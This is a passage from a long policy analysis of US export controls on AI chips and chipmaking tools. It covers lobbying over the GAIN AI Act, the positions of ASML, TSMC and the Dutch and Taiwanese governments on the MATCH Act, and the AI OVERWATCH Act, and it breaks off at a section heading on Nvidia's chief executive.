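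The sponsors made many changes in response to such complaints. On 6 November they and four other senators introduced a separate bill, U.S. Congress' *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025). It counted an order as backlog only if the customer had documented it and the seller could not fill it within normal delivery times. It let sellers keep prices and customers' names private, excluded chips not designed or marketed for data centres, and required licences only for buyers based in, or controlled from, China and other countries of concern. Nvidia and SIA still opposed it, so drafting errors cannot have been their only objection.

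The new text also offered cloud companies something. BIS could designate an American company as a "trusted United States person", which could then send chips to its own data centres in most countries without the usual licences. In return the company would have to:

- meet security standards;
- keep at least half of its computing power in the United States;
- limit ownership by entities from countries of concern to 10%;
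- undergo annual audits.

The bill also exempted chips that a company makes exclusively for its own use, as Google and Amazon do with some of theirs.

The November bill offered less to start-ups and universities, which the September text had named as beneficiaries. It gave officials no power to choose between American buyers who wanted the same chips, so Nvidia could still serve its biggest customers first.

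### In the Senate's bill, but not the House's

Roger Wicker, who chairs the Senate committee that drafts the defence bill, included the act in his package of amendments. David Sacks urged Republican senators to remove it. The administration thought it would undermine a strategy of selling American chips around the world and conflict with recent deals on sales to China, according to Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). The senators kept it, and on 9 October the Senate passed the defence bill by 77 votes to 20.

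The House had already passed its own version without the act (Washington Technology, *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment*, 2025), so negotiators from the two chambers had to decide whether to keep it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, had campaigned for the act since September. Its president, Brad Carson, said that "every advanced chip sold abroad is a chip the U.S. cannot use" (statement reproduced in Gizmodo).

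Nvidia said that the bill was unnecessary, because the company would not deprive American customers to supply foreign ones, and that it would restrict global competition. If the claim about customers was right, the 15-day wait would have meant little more than paperwork and delay for Nvidia. That makes its determination to stop the bill harder to explain, unless it feared that the backlog rule would block sales that deprived no one.

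The customers' support became public in mid-November. Business Recorder's *Amazon, Microsoft back effort to restrict Nvidia’s exports to China, WSJ reports* (2025) relays a Wall Street Journal report that Microsoft had openly endorsed the act and that officials at Amazon's cloud division had told Senate staff privately that they supported it.

AMD's position is harder to establish. The act would have restricted AMD's sales to China too, and the company belongs to SIA. According to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026), AMD was lobbying alongside Nvidia in September 2026 to remove or weaken later export-control bills.

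The Information Technology Industry Council, a broader trade association, also opposed the act. Its 80 members design chips, run cloud services and build AI models. Its president argued that the act would strain BIS and make it harder for American chip companies to compete with Chinese ones (ITI, 2025).

| Company or group | Position on the act | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Against | Public statements |
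| SIA | Against | Letter to Congress |
| ITI | Against | Letter to Congress |
| AMD | Probably against | Its interests and later lobbying |
| Microsoft | For | Public endorsement, as reported |
| Amazon | For | Private remarks, as reported |
| Anthropic | For | Press report |
| Google and Meta | None | Press report |

On 19 November, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that the White House office that deals with Congress had joined Sacks's campaign. Officials were calling senior members, including Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, to ask them to oppose the act. Axios now put the act's chances at "slim to none". In early December, the negotiators left it out of the final bill. Transport Topics' *Nvidia’s Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight* calls the decision a major win for Nvidia and a loss for Microsoft and Amazon.

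Part of the idea survived in weaker form in the January 2026 BIS rule that opened the way for H200 sales. Exporters had to protect production capacity for American customers and certify that the United States had "sufficient" supply, according to Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). But BIS did not give American customers 15 days to claim the chips, so they had no formal way to contradict a seller's certificate.

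### Why might the buyers hold back?

When a few companies buy most of the chips, they can become a lobby against a concentrated seller. Suppose that keeping chips in the country is worth $10 billion to American buyers, and that a $10 million campaign raises the chance of this by one percentage point. A cloud company that would get a fifth of the benefit has an expected gain of $20 million, so it would come out ahead even if it paid for the whole campaign itself. Five companies own most of the world's AI chips, so several might find such a campaign worthwhile.

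In Wilson's terms, this is interest-group politics, with a few large companies on each side. But each large buyer may wait for another to pay for a campaign, and one that depends on Nvidia may also fear retaliation. Suppose the cloud company sees a 1% chance that Nvidia will respond to a public campaign by moving it down the waiting list, and that the delay would cost it $1 billion. The expected cost is $10 million, which wipes out its profit from the campaign. It might then speak to Senate staff in private or leave the campaign to others.

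Amazon supported the act privately, which fits this account but is not clear evidence that it kept quiet for fear of Nvidia. Outlook Business' *Amazon Joins Microsoft to Push AI Bill* calls the disagreement a rare public split between Nvidia and two of its largest customers, and stresses how heavily both rely on Nvidia. But the White House opposed the act by then, and Amazon needs the government's goodwill on many other subjects, so it also had reason to be discreet.

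The other companies fit this explanation less well. Dependence on Nvidia should make a company quieter, but Microsoft spoke more openly than Amazon, which has shipped far more computing power of its own design. Google has the most chips of its own and should have had the least to fear from Nvidia, yet it took no position. Google has begun selling its chips to other companies, so it has some of a seller's interests as well as a buyer's, which may explain its silence better than fear of Nvidia does.

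Nvidia also has reasons not to punish a customer. Microsoft and Amazon are among its biggest buyers, both are developing alternatives to its chips, and retaliation would give competition authorities evidence against the company. A customer might still worry about small delays that it could never prove were deliberate.

Some AI developers depend on Nvidia for money as well as chips. In November 2025, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. The deal did not visibly soften Anthropic's support for export controls. In February 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, met Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee and then Warren, who was working with Banks on what she called a "re-work" of the GAIN AI Act, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Anthropic left ITI in September because the association was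 trying to remove three export-control bills from that year's defence bill.

Anthropic may be unusual, because Amodei had argued for chip controls long before the investment and the company can also train its models on chips from Google and Amazon. A smaller cloud company that rents out only Nvidia's chips, and has borrowed money to buy them, would risk more by opposing Nvidia.

### Did Nvidia win, or did the White House?

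The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* says Jensen Huang met Trump and the act then "vanished" from the defence bill. The meeting was on 3 December, two weeks after Axios reported that the act had almost no chance. The meeting may have removed any remaining doubt, but the White House had already begun its campaign in Congress.

The GAIN AI Act's absence from the House's defence bill made it vulnerable but did not rule it out of the final version. The FIGHT China Act, which would restrict American investment in Chinese technology, was also in the Senate's bill and missing from the House's. Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025) quotes a source close to the negotiations who was confident that the FIGHT China Act would be included. One important difference is that Nvidia and the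 White House were both working against the GAIN AI Act.

Sacks and a coalition of technology companies also tried to use the defence bill to stop states from regulating AI, but the same negotiators did not include the measure. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) reports that on 2 December Scalise said the bill "wasn't the best place" for it. So the administration and its allies kept one disputed measure out of the bill but failed to add another, which agrees with Baumgartner and colleagues' finding that defending the existing policy was one of the best predictors of success.

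Nvidia's influence is harder to separate from the White House's own views. Axios reported in November that Huang had convinced key officials that an American company should serve the Chinese market. The officials may have opposed the act because of him, but Sacks had his own theory that selling chips abroad would strengthen American leadership. Huang had also lost an argument inside the administration shortly before, when he asked Trump to discuss chip sales with Xi Jinping and other officials defeated the idea.

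A year later, Eastland said that Nvidia had led the campaign against the act and the White House had backed it. At a Senate hearing in December 2026, Banks told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat his bill. Nvidia reported spending about that much on all its federal lobbying in 2025, so it must have spent less on this bill alone.

Amazon and Microsoft, which buy the chips, together reported about $27 million of lobbying in 2025, more than five times Nvidia's total. But they lobby on many subjects, and their disclosures do not show how much they spent on this one. The act threatened Nvidia's access to a whole market, while it offered Microsoft and Amazon earlier delivery of chips they would probably get anyway. The two buyers therefore had good reason to support the act, but much less reason than Nvidia to quarrel with a president over it.

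White House opposition was probably decisive, and Nvidia probably helped cause it. The buyers' half-hearted support then made the act easier to drop. Events in 2026 support this reading. Nvidia and AMD lobbied against the three bills that Anthropic defended, but the White House had given Congress technical help with the texts, and by September the Senate's package included all three. Technical help is not an endorsement, and other things had changed too, but Nvidia's lobbying was less successful when the White House was not leading the opposition.

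### Rules on the buyers themselves

Microsoft and Amazon supported a rule that restricted their supplier and their Chinese competitors. They may not support compute governance more generally, since many of its rules would apply to them. For example, a government that wants to know who is training a large model may need cloud companies to identify their customers, report large training runs or refuse service.

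The history of the GAIN AI Act gives some support to this objection. Both companies opposed the Diffusion Rule, which limited their foreign data centres, and welcomed changes to the act after its sponsors added the exemption for trusted companies. The exemption had conditions, including the audits, so the companies were not rejecting all oversight. But it appealed to them because they would need fewer licences than before.

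ITI, which represents cloud companies as well as chip designers, also criticised the Remote Access Security Act, the bill on chips rented through the cloud. It said the bill could harm American companies' competitiveness and asked for a narrower version. In June 2026 Representatives John Moolenaar and Josh Gottheimer proposed a different measure, which would give cloud companies tools to detect and report suspicious customers, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation To Close Loophole* (2026). A monitoring rule like this creates work for a cloud company and may lose it customers, without getting it any extra chips.

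Microsoft also backed the attempt to block state AI laws. Fred Humphries, its head of US government affairs, warned of "50 conflicting approaches to AI safety and security", according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws*. A company can dislike fifty sets of rules and still accept a single national one, so this is weaker evidence than Microsoft's opposition to the Diffusion Rule.

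Anthropic is a partial exception. Amodei says the company supported SB 53, a California law that requires the largest AI developers, including Anthropic, to publish their safety protocols. Its support shows that a buyer can favour rules on itself as well as on its suppliers. But publishing a protocol is a much smaller burden than giving up computing power, so a regulator cannot infer from this support how Anthropic would respond to a limit on its own training runs.

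## Do ASML and TSMC have the same kind of power over rules?

The White House helped Nvidia defeat the GAIN AI Act in 2025. ASML and TSMC are even harder to replace than Nvidia, but they are foreign companies, so an American rule that hurts them threatens few American jobs and loses politicians few votes. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, told Gordon that many foreign suppliers lack Nvidia's political influence.

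### Two governments, one company

The United States can restrict sales of ASML's machines to China by claiming jurisdiction over them because of the American parts or technology they contain, or by persuading the Dutch government to refuse export licences.

The US claims jurisdiction partly through the foreign direct product rule and partly through a test of American content. Normally, a foreign product bound for China falls under US export law if controlled American parts make up more than 25% of its value. In October 2023 BIS cut that limit to zero for some ASML machines going to advanced Chinese chip factories. ASML cannot easily remove the American parts, because its subsidiary Cymer makes light sources for its machines in San Diego.

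The US government has mostly relied on persuading the Dutch, who have much more to lose from a restriction on ASML than Americans have from one on Nvidia. ASML's 2025 sales of €32.7 billion were almost 3% of Dutch GDP. Nvidia sold several times as much, but its sales were less than 1% of American GDP. TSMC's sales were more than a tenth of Taiwan's GDP. Sales overstate what a company adds to its home economy, because some of the money pays for imported parts, but the differences are large enough that the comparison still holds.

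ASML and TSMC should therefore have a lot of structural power (influence that comes from officials' fear of what a firm might do) over their own governments. It is less obvious that this power helps them in Washington.

### The machines China could still buy

In 2019, under heavy American pressure, the Dutch government blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China at the last minute, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). It did this by letting an export licence lapse. ASML has still not shipped an EUV machine to China.

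Chinese chipmakers bought deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines instead. These use longer-wavelength light, which prints coarser patterns. The best of them, called immersion machines, put water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. A factory can print finer features by exposing each wafer several times. This costs more and ruins more chips, but Huawei's AI chips are made this way.

The United States restricted its own toolmakers' sales to advanced Chinese factories in October 2022. Dutch controls on immersion lithography machines took effect almost a year later. Both governments then extended their controls in stages.

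| Date | New restriction | What ASML could still sell to China |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | No licence for EUV machines | All DUV machines |
| September 2023 | Dutch licence needed for newer immersion machines | Two older immersion models, and newer ones under existing licences until the end of the year |
| October 2023 | US control on the two older models for advanced factories | The same models for less advanced factories |
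| September 2024 | Dutch licence needed for the two older models | Simpler DUV machines, and immersion machines with a licence |

ASML objected publicly throughout. Peter Wennink, its chief executive until April 2024, said that China would develop its own machines if it could not buy them. His successor, Christophe Fouquet, said in September 2024 that the American campaign was becoming more about economics than security. Wennink's warning resembles Jensen Huang's argument about Huawei and has the same weakness, since ASML also profits if officials believe it.

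The objections did not stop any of the controls in the table, but ASML made a lot of money from the gaps between them. China accounted for nearly half of its machine sales in early 2024. IO+ reports that Chinese manufacturers bought more than $13 billion of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, and that over 300 are now thought to be running in China. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) adds that two Chinese memory makers, CXMT and YMTC, have stockpiled enough machines for three years of expansion.

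ASML's lobbying may not have caused the delay. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by Gordon, says that Dutch and Japanese officials resisted any serious alignment with American controls under Biden. Jennifer Lind, a political scientist, told Gordon that governments are often reluctant to stop their firms from selling abroad, because the income pays for research. If Dutch ministers were slow for that reason, ASML had structural power over them whether or not it lobbied. But the ministers also wanted to keep control of Dutch export policy and to trade with China, and they might have moved just as slowly to restrict a less important company.

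### The threat to grow elsewhere

Two episodes in the Netherlands in January 2024 help show the limits of ASML's influence. On 1 January, the company announced that the government had partly revoked a licence for shipping immersion machines to China. Later that month, its chief executive, Peter Wennink, criticised proposals to limit labour migration. About 40% of ASML's Dutch workforce came from abroad, and he said the company would grow elsewhere if it could not hire the people it needed.

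In March Dutch newspapers reported that ASML was considering expanding abroad. Later that month the government announced Project Beethoven, a €2.5 billion package for housing, transport, education and the electricity grid around Eindhoven, where ASML has its headquarters. In April ASML signed a preliminary agreement with the city to expand there.

Within three months, the same Dutch ministers gave ASML's region billions of euros and revoked one of the company's export licences. The Netherlands could approve the money on its own, but keeping the licence in place would have meant refusing the United States. ASML could threaten to build its next offices in another country, but moving would not free it from American export controls, which apply to machines with American parts wherever ASML assembles them.

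The package is good evidence of structural power, but it had other causes too. Eindhoven as a whole was short of housing and electricity, and local officials had also been asking for money. Revoking the licence also affected only a few customers, so the government gave up much less of ASML's business than it might seem.

### How the MATCH Act would work

In April 2026 members of both parties in Congress introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. It would give allies a deadline to match American controls on chipmaking tools. If they missed it, the United States would apply its controls to their companies directly.

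The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) sets out four steps:

1. Within 60 days, the Commerce and State departments list the tools and the Chinese factories that the controls should cover.
2. They negotiate with the countries that make such tools, mainly the Netherlands and Japan, and consider what incentives to offer them.
3. By day 150, they certify for each country either that its controls match or that diplomacy has failed and more delay would materially harm national security. They can extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days.
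4. If diplomacy has failed, Commerce takes jurisdiction over that country's tools and restricts their sale throughout China. It also requires licences for servicing machines in the listed factories, and it refuses those licences.

The Senate bill has its own test for a chokepoint. It covers a tool unless manufacturers in China or another country of concern can meet 75% of those countries' demand with a product as good as the market leader's. Officials would judge quality by whether a chipmaker outside those countries would be equally willing to use the rival tool in mass production. The bill also covers some listed tools regardless of this test, including every immersion DUV machine.

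The claim of jurisdiction covers any foreign machine that contains controlled American content, however little, or a chip presumably made using American technology. Nearly every modern machine contains chips, so ASML could not escape the claim by replacing a few American suppliers.

A week after the Senate bill appeared, Representative Michael Baumgartner offered a milder version of his House bill, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

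| | Senate bill, 13 April | House substitute, 20 April |
|---|---|---|
| Time for negotiation | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
| Servicing at listed factories | Licence required, and Commerce refuses it | Licence required, with no policy of refusal |
| Expiry | None | After five years |

Both versions generally exempt existing factories in China owned by non-Chinese companies, including TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix. Both also let Commerce withdraw its controls once an ally adopts its own, but require Commerce to restore them if the ally later weakens its rules. The United States would therefore keep checking, long after the negotiations ended, how strictly the Dutch government licenses ASML.

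### Why servicing matters

Since Chinese factories have already stockpiled machines, a ban on new sales would take years to have its full effect. A ban on servicing could have an effect much sooner. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, ASML and Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest toolmaker, keep staff at Chinese factories to calibrate machines and replace worn parts. Some experts it cites think the machines would stop working within a year without this help. IO+ expects a milder effect, with the share of usable chips falling within 12 to 18 months.

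ChinaTalk doubts that the factories would stop if ASML left. Most of the engineers who service the machines in China are Chinese, and local companies could hire them. Parts would be harder to replace. A DUV machine occasionally needs a new laser, usually from Cymer or the Japanese company Gigaphoton, and it is unclear whether those suppliers could still deliver. A Chinese company, Beijing RSLaser, might take over some of the work.

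ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, estimated that a full servicing ban would cut the company's revenue by 14 to 15% and its operating income by 16 to 17%. Based on 2025 revenue, the company would lose €4.6 billion to €4.9 billion in sales. The servicing revenue at risk is usually estimated at only $1 billion to $1.5 billion, so Dassen's figure presumably includes lost sales of new machines that customers wouldn't buy if ASML couldn't maintain them.

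China's importance to ASML is already falling. Zhang (2026) reports in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* that China accounted for 29.1% of the company's net sales in 2025, and that ASML expects about 20% in 2026. The Next Web gives 33% for 2025, probably because it counts only machine sales, not servicing.

### What American toolmakers want

The main American toolmakers, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, are not allowed to service machines in advanced Chinese factories, but ASML and Tokyo Electron still are. ChinaTalk estimates that such work brings in as much as a quarter of some foreign companies' income.

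The American companies have complained about the controls for years. Lim (2025), in *The U.S.’s chipmaking sector is ringing the alarm about Washington’s chip war*, writes that their warnings were unconvincing while the AI boom kept their revenue at record levels, but that the effects were starting to appear in their accounts by February 2025. Applied Materials has since forecast that it will lose $600 million to $710 million of Chinese revenue in its 2026 financial year, according to The Next Web. Lam Research expects China's share of its revenue to fall from 43% to below 30%.

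Foreign competitors seem to have picked up some of this business. In *Selling the Forges of the Future*, the House Select Committee on the CCP examined five large toolmakers and found that the non-American ones sold substantially more to restricted Chinese companies as the United States tightened its controls on American firms. That doesn't prove they took sales from American rivals, because Chinese chipmakers were also stockpiling and buying more tools overall.

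Suppose Chinese factories buy $10 billion of etching tools a year, $6 billion from Lam and $4 billion from Tokyo Electron. If the United States restricts only Lam, Lam loses $6 billion and Tokyo Electron may gain most of it. If Japan also restricts Tokyo Electron, Lam still loses $6 billion, but its rival doesn't get extra income to spend on better tools. Lam would therefore prefer no controls at all, but would rather have controls on everyone than on itself alone.

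The bill's sponsors make the same argument. In Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*, the Republican senator Pete Ricketts says the current arrangement "puts American companies last". The House substitute bars Commerce from using the deadline extension in a way that would harm American companies' technological lead over allied companies. It also states that nothing in the act directs officials to impose controls that allies do not match. This fits Stigler's theory that an industry will try to turn regulation to its advantage.

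But American companies would gain less from restricting ASML than from restricting Tokyo Electron. No American company sells a competing lithography machine, so none could win ASML's customers. A Chinese factory that cannot get more lithography machines will also need fewer etching tools, so Lam and Applied Materials might lose sales if the bill restricts ASML.

The changes to the House bill in April fit this pattern. The first version alarmed toolmakers in the United States as well as abroad. Freifeld reported for Reuters that the new draft dropped a countrywide ban on cryogenic etching tools, which Lam and Tokyo Electron make, but kept one on ASML's immersion machines. Unlike ASML, Tokyo Electron had an American company, Lam, on its side.

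The concession may have been worth little, because existing controls already kept these etching tools from Chinese chipmakers, according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmakers amend new restrictions on Chinese chipmakers*. Members of Congress also had a security reason to be stricter on lithography. According to ChinaTalk, lithography is where China is furthest behind, while its etching and deposition tools are at or near the level needed for advanced chips.

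### The Dutch campaign

ASML's most visible advocates have been Dutch ministers, whereas Nvidia sent its own chief executive to the White House. By June 2026 Dutch cabinet members were in Washington for the second time in a short period to discuss the bill, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). In November the Foreign Ministry called the bill's reach into other countries "unacceptable". The foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, then said during a visit to Beijing that his government was trying to stop it from passing.

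The Dutch also looked for help in Europe. *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies' expense*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that relays Reuters and Bloomberg reports, quotes the EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, as saying that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". France's trade minister said that all the EU's trade instruments remained available, though Paris would not react impulsively. Germany also has an interest, since the rules could affect Zeiss and Trumpf, two German suppliers of ASML, according to UA.News' *Премьер Нидерландов назвал законопроект США о чипах крайне неосторожным*.

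A cabinet can offer things a company cannot, such as cooperation on other security problems or restraint in a trade dispute. But it has little to offer a member of Congress who wants to look tough on China. Berendsen may even have helped the bill's supporters by making his statement in Beijing, because they could then present the Dutch position as one that China liked.

As of 4 December 2026, the campaign had not kept the act out of the annual defence bill. Eastland reported that day that Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval needed to include it, along with two bills on AI chips. Both chambers still had to pass the defence bill, and its final text was not yet public. European officials worried that their objections would reach Congress too late.

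Eastland calls one late change a small win for toolmakers. ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines, whereas an earlier text would have banned the work outright. But the House substitute had already made this change in April, before the ministers' visit in June, while the Senate bill had kept the policy of refusing permission. The negotiators may have chosen the House's wording. If so, the toolmakers' complaints in April probably did more to bring about the change than the Dutch campaign in the autumn.

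The change could still be worth billions of euros to ASML. It would leave the decision to officials who can approve one repair and refuse another, and who can be stricter or more lenient under a different president. ASML and the Dutch government could then lobby over individual licences, as Nvidia did over the H200. The change would also work against one purpose of the bill, to take discretion over these controls away from the Commerce Department.

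### TSMC gives up its second-largest customer

TSMC also obeyed American export controls when doing so meant losing an important customer. In May 2020 BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs with American equipment. TSMC stopped accepting new orders from Huawei and ended deliveries by mid-September. Huawei had been its second-largest customer and had provided about 14% of its revenue the year before.

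TSMC had little reason to fight BIS, so this does not show that it had no power. Other customers wanted the factory space, and TSMC's revenue rose by about a quarter in 2020. If it had defied BIS, it could have lost the American tools and software that its factories use. A company with spare capacity and no replacement for Huawei might have lobbied much harder.

On the day of the Huawei rule, TSMC announced a $12 billion factory in Arizona. The announcement did not protect its sales to Huawei, if that was the aim. TSMC raised its planned investment to $40 billion in 2022, $65 billion in 2024 and $165 billion in March 2025, when its chief executive, C. C. Wei, appeared with Trump at the White House.

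American subsidies paid for part of the expansion. TrendForce notes that TSMC drew on CHIPS Act money. The company's award included $6.6 billion in grants. Gordon reports that companies wanting the subsidies had to agree not to expand advanced production in China. In this case the United States bought TSMC's cooperation and didn't need to claim jurisdiction over its factories in Taiwan.

### Tariffs and investment

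The second Trump administration preferred tariffs to subsidies. In May 2025, while the Commerce Department was considering a tariff on imported chips, TSMC's Arizona subsidiary warned in a written comment that new import restrictions could create uncertainty for its investment there. This was lobbying, but it carried weight because of TSMC's structural power, since officials wanted the factories and TSMC could delay them.

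In August 2025 Trump promised to exempt companies building in the United States from the planned tariff, and Taiwan's government said that TSMC would qualify. The January 2026 tariff on the H200 and similar chips also exempted those bound for American data centres. TSMC's American customers would have paid much of any wider tariff through higher prices, which gave officials another reason to hold back, even without TSMC paying lobbyists.

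Trump describes the relationship the other way round. In December 2026 he predicted that the United States would have almost half of the world's chip manufacturing by the end of his term, and linked this to his tariffs. *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects* (Neenan, 2026) adds that AI investment and CHIPS Act money also contributed. $65 billion of TSMC's planned investment predates Trump's return to office, so his second-term tariffs can explain at most the other $100 billion. Demand from Nvidia and other American customers was also growing quickly.

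TSMC probably won its exemption by giving the administration something it could announce. Huang also offered Trump investment as part of his case for selling the H20. But TSMC's request was much easier to grant, because it wanted to keep selling to Americans, while Nvidia wanted permission to sell to a rival of the United States.

### Taiwan's silicon shield

Many people in Taiwan see TSMC as part of the island's defence. They call it the "sacred mountain that protects the nation", and politicians speak of a "silicon shield". The idea is that China would hurt its own economy by attacking the source of its chips, and that the United States would want to defend Taiwan to protect its own chip supply.

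Export controls weaken this argument for China, which has less to lose from an attack if it already cannot buy TSMC's best AI chips. The Arizona factories would weaken it for the United States if they eventually make enough chips to replace those from Taiwan. Some doubt that chips would decide either country's actions in a war, since Beijing's claim to Taiwan is much older than TSMC.

Belief in the shield affects how Taiwan regulates TSMC, whether or not the shield works. The government owns about 6% of the company, which needs its approval for large foreign investments. The government also wants TSMC to keep its newest manufacturing processes in Taiwan and use older ones in its overseas factories. In September 2025, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick proposed that half of the chips the United States needs be made in the United States. Taiwan's vice-premier, Cheng Li-chiun, said Taiwan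 would not agree to such a split.

Taiwan's government both protects and restricts TSMC because the company is so important. The Dutch cabinet spent money to persuade ASML to grow at home, whereas Taiwan can forbid TSMC from moving its best technology abroad. Taiwan also depends on the United States for weapons and may need its help in a war, so it would risk more than the Netherlands by openly fighting an American export control.

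### Is a foreign company easier to regulate?

IO+ cites critics who see a double standard in American policy. The administration let Nvidia sell the H200 to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds, while Congress considered cutting ASML off from its Chinese customers. In James Q. Wilson's terms, the MATCH Act would put much of its cost on a few companies, most of whose workers can't vote in American elections, and would benefit some American companies. That makes it easier to pass than a rule whose costs fall on Nvidia.

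The history of the controls suggests that foreign companies are harder to regulate than American ones. In October 2022 the United States restricted Applied Materials, Lam and KLA first, because BIS had clear authority over them and could act at once. The Dutch took almost another year to restrict immersion machines, and the two countries' rules on servicing still differed four years later. The American toolmakers spent those years complaining that their foreign competitors faced weaker rules.

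Congress may find it easier to vote for a rule on ASML than one on Nvidia, but the ASML rule will be harder to enforce. American officials need Dutch help to learn where each machine is and who is repairing it. China adopted decrees in 2026 that threaten heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions, so ASML might be unable to obey both American and Chinese rules. The Dutch government would also have less reason to investigate violations if it regarded the American demand as illegitimate.

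ASML and TSMC have their greatest structural power at home, and their governments restricted sales to China mainly when the United States pressed them to. This suggests governments are slow to restrict their own leading companies for another country's benefit. The American toolmakers are a partial exception, perhaps because the restrictions benefited America's own security and no single toolmaker had Nvidia's access to the president.

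If the MATCH Act passes with the softer wording and allies do not adopt matching controls, BIS will have to decide how often to let ASML's engineers do work in China that American toolmakers are barred from doing. If BIS grants licenses generously, it would calm the Dutch but leave American companies with much of the disadvantage that the bill's sponsors promised to remove.

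## Why did Congress turn against Nvidia in late 2026?

Two bills on AI chips, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the Chip Security Act, moved through Congress in 2026 alongside the MATCH Act, and all three had strong support by July. In late October a scandal broke over one of Nvidia's customers, and two weeks later Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive. He got his job back after 11 days, but by early December congressional leaders had agreed to put all three bills in the annual defence bill (the NDAA). A year earlier, Nvidia and the White House had kept the GAIN AI Act out of the previous NDAA.

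### Support before the scandal

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act 42 to 2 in January 2026, as Kasanmascheff (2026) reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. Senator Jim Banks introduced a Senate version on 30 April with three sponsors from each party, including himself and Elizabeth Warren.

In July senior senators put all three bills in the manager's amendment to the defence bill, a package of changes that the bill's leaders agree on and propose together. The technology industry strongly opposed all three, and the administration had taken no public position, according to a news item on Banks's website (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Tech*, 2026). Banks presented his bill as support for the president, and his office said that it "codifies President Trump's restrictions" on the most advanced chips (Office of Senator Jim Banks,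 *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). This probably made the bill easier for Republicans to back. Beijing called the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

Reports differ on whether the Senate had adopted the bills. Mills writes that the Senate added the AI OVERWATCH Act to the defence bill in July, but Kasanmascheff describes the chip ban as still part of a proposed amendment on 23 November. The House had passed a defence bill with no comparable measure, so negotiators from the two chambers would have to decide whether to include one in the final bill, as they had with the GAIN AI Act.

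In September Nvidia and AMD tried to repeat the previous year's result by pressing the White House and senior Commerce officials to get lawmakers to remove or soften the provisions, according to a Politico report that Mills summarises. Huang still had excellent access. That month he and AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, attended the state dinner for Xi Jinping, and he was due at the White House on 29 September to meet Trump and the House speaker, Mike Johnson.

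### What the AI OVERWATCH Act would do

The final text was not public on 4 December 2026. The April version, the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), sorts data-centre chips using the same performance score as existing controls. It applies to sales to companies based in China, Russia and a few other countries, and to their subsidiaries anywhere.

| Type of chip | Could BIS license its sale to a Chinese company? |
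|---|---|
| Scores 21,000 or more, such as Blackwell | No |
| First marketed after 1 January 2026 and scores 4,800 or more | No |
| Older and scores from 4,800 to just under 21,000, such as the H200 | Not at first, then case by case |
| Scores lower but has very fast memory, such as the H20 | Not at first, then case by case |

The second row would make it much harder for Nvidia to design new chips to fit the rules, as it did with the A800 and H20. A new chip would have to score below 4,800, less than a third of an H100's score, whereas without the second row Nvidia could introduce a chip with a score of 20,900 and apply to sell it in China.

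The bill would cancel existing licences for the H200 and H20 and make BIS refuse all new applications for those chips until 14 days after the administration sends Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy". The strategy would have to assess, among other things, whether being able to buy American chips would slow China's own chip development, as Nvidia has long claimed. The April text sets no deadline for the strategy, so the administration could shorten or prolong the halt in sales by choosing when to submit it.

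After that, BIS would have to send Congress each application, including the quantity, the buyer and every condition, at least 30 days before approving it. It would also have to certify that the sale would not help China's military or reduce the supply of chips to Americans. BIS now keeps most licence conditions secret, so members of Congress would learn much more about what Nvidia had obtained.

The House version, as introduced, would also let Congress block certain licences within 30 days by enacting a joint resolution. But the president could veto the resolution, and overriding the veto would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber, so Congress could rarely stop a sale that the president wanted.

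News reports disagree about how long the ban on the fastest chips would last. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) call it permanent in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, while Eastland reports that it would last at least 18 months. According to the July item on Banks's website, senators had cut it from two years to 18 months. The April text probably explains why the reports differ. It gives the ban no end date, but BIS could change the technical definition of a banned chip starting 24 months after the strategy arrives. BIS could then raise the 21,000 limit and license chips it previously had to refuse. If later drafts only reduced the 24 months to 18, all of these reports describe the same provision.

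Even then, BIS would have to consult Congress 30 days before making the change and win a majority on the committee of agencies that reviews export licences. It also could not make a change that would harm national security.

### Megaspeed and Huang's resignation

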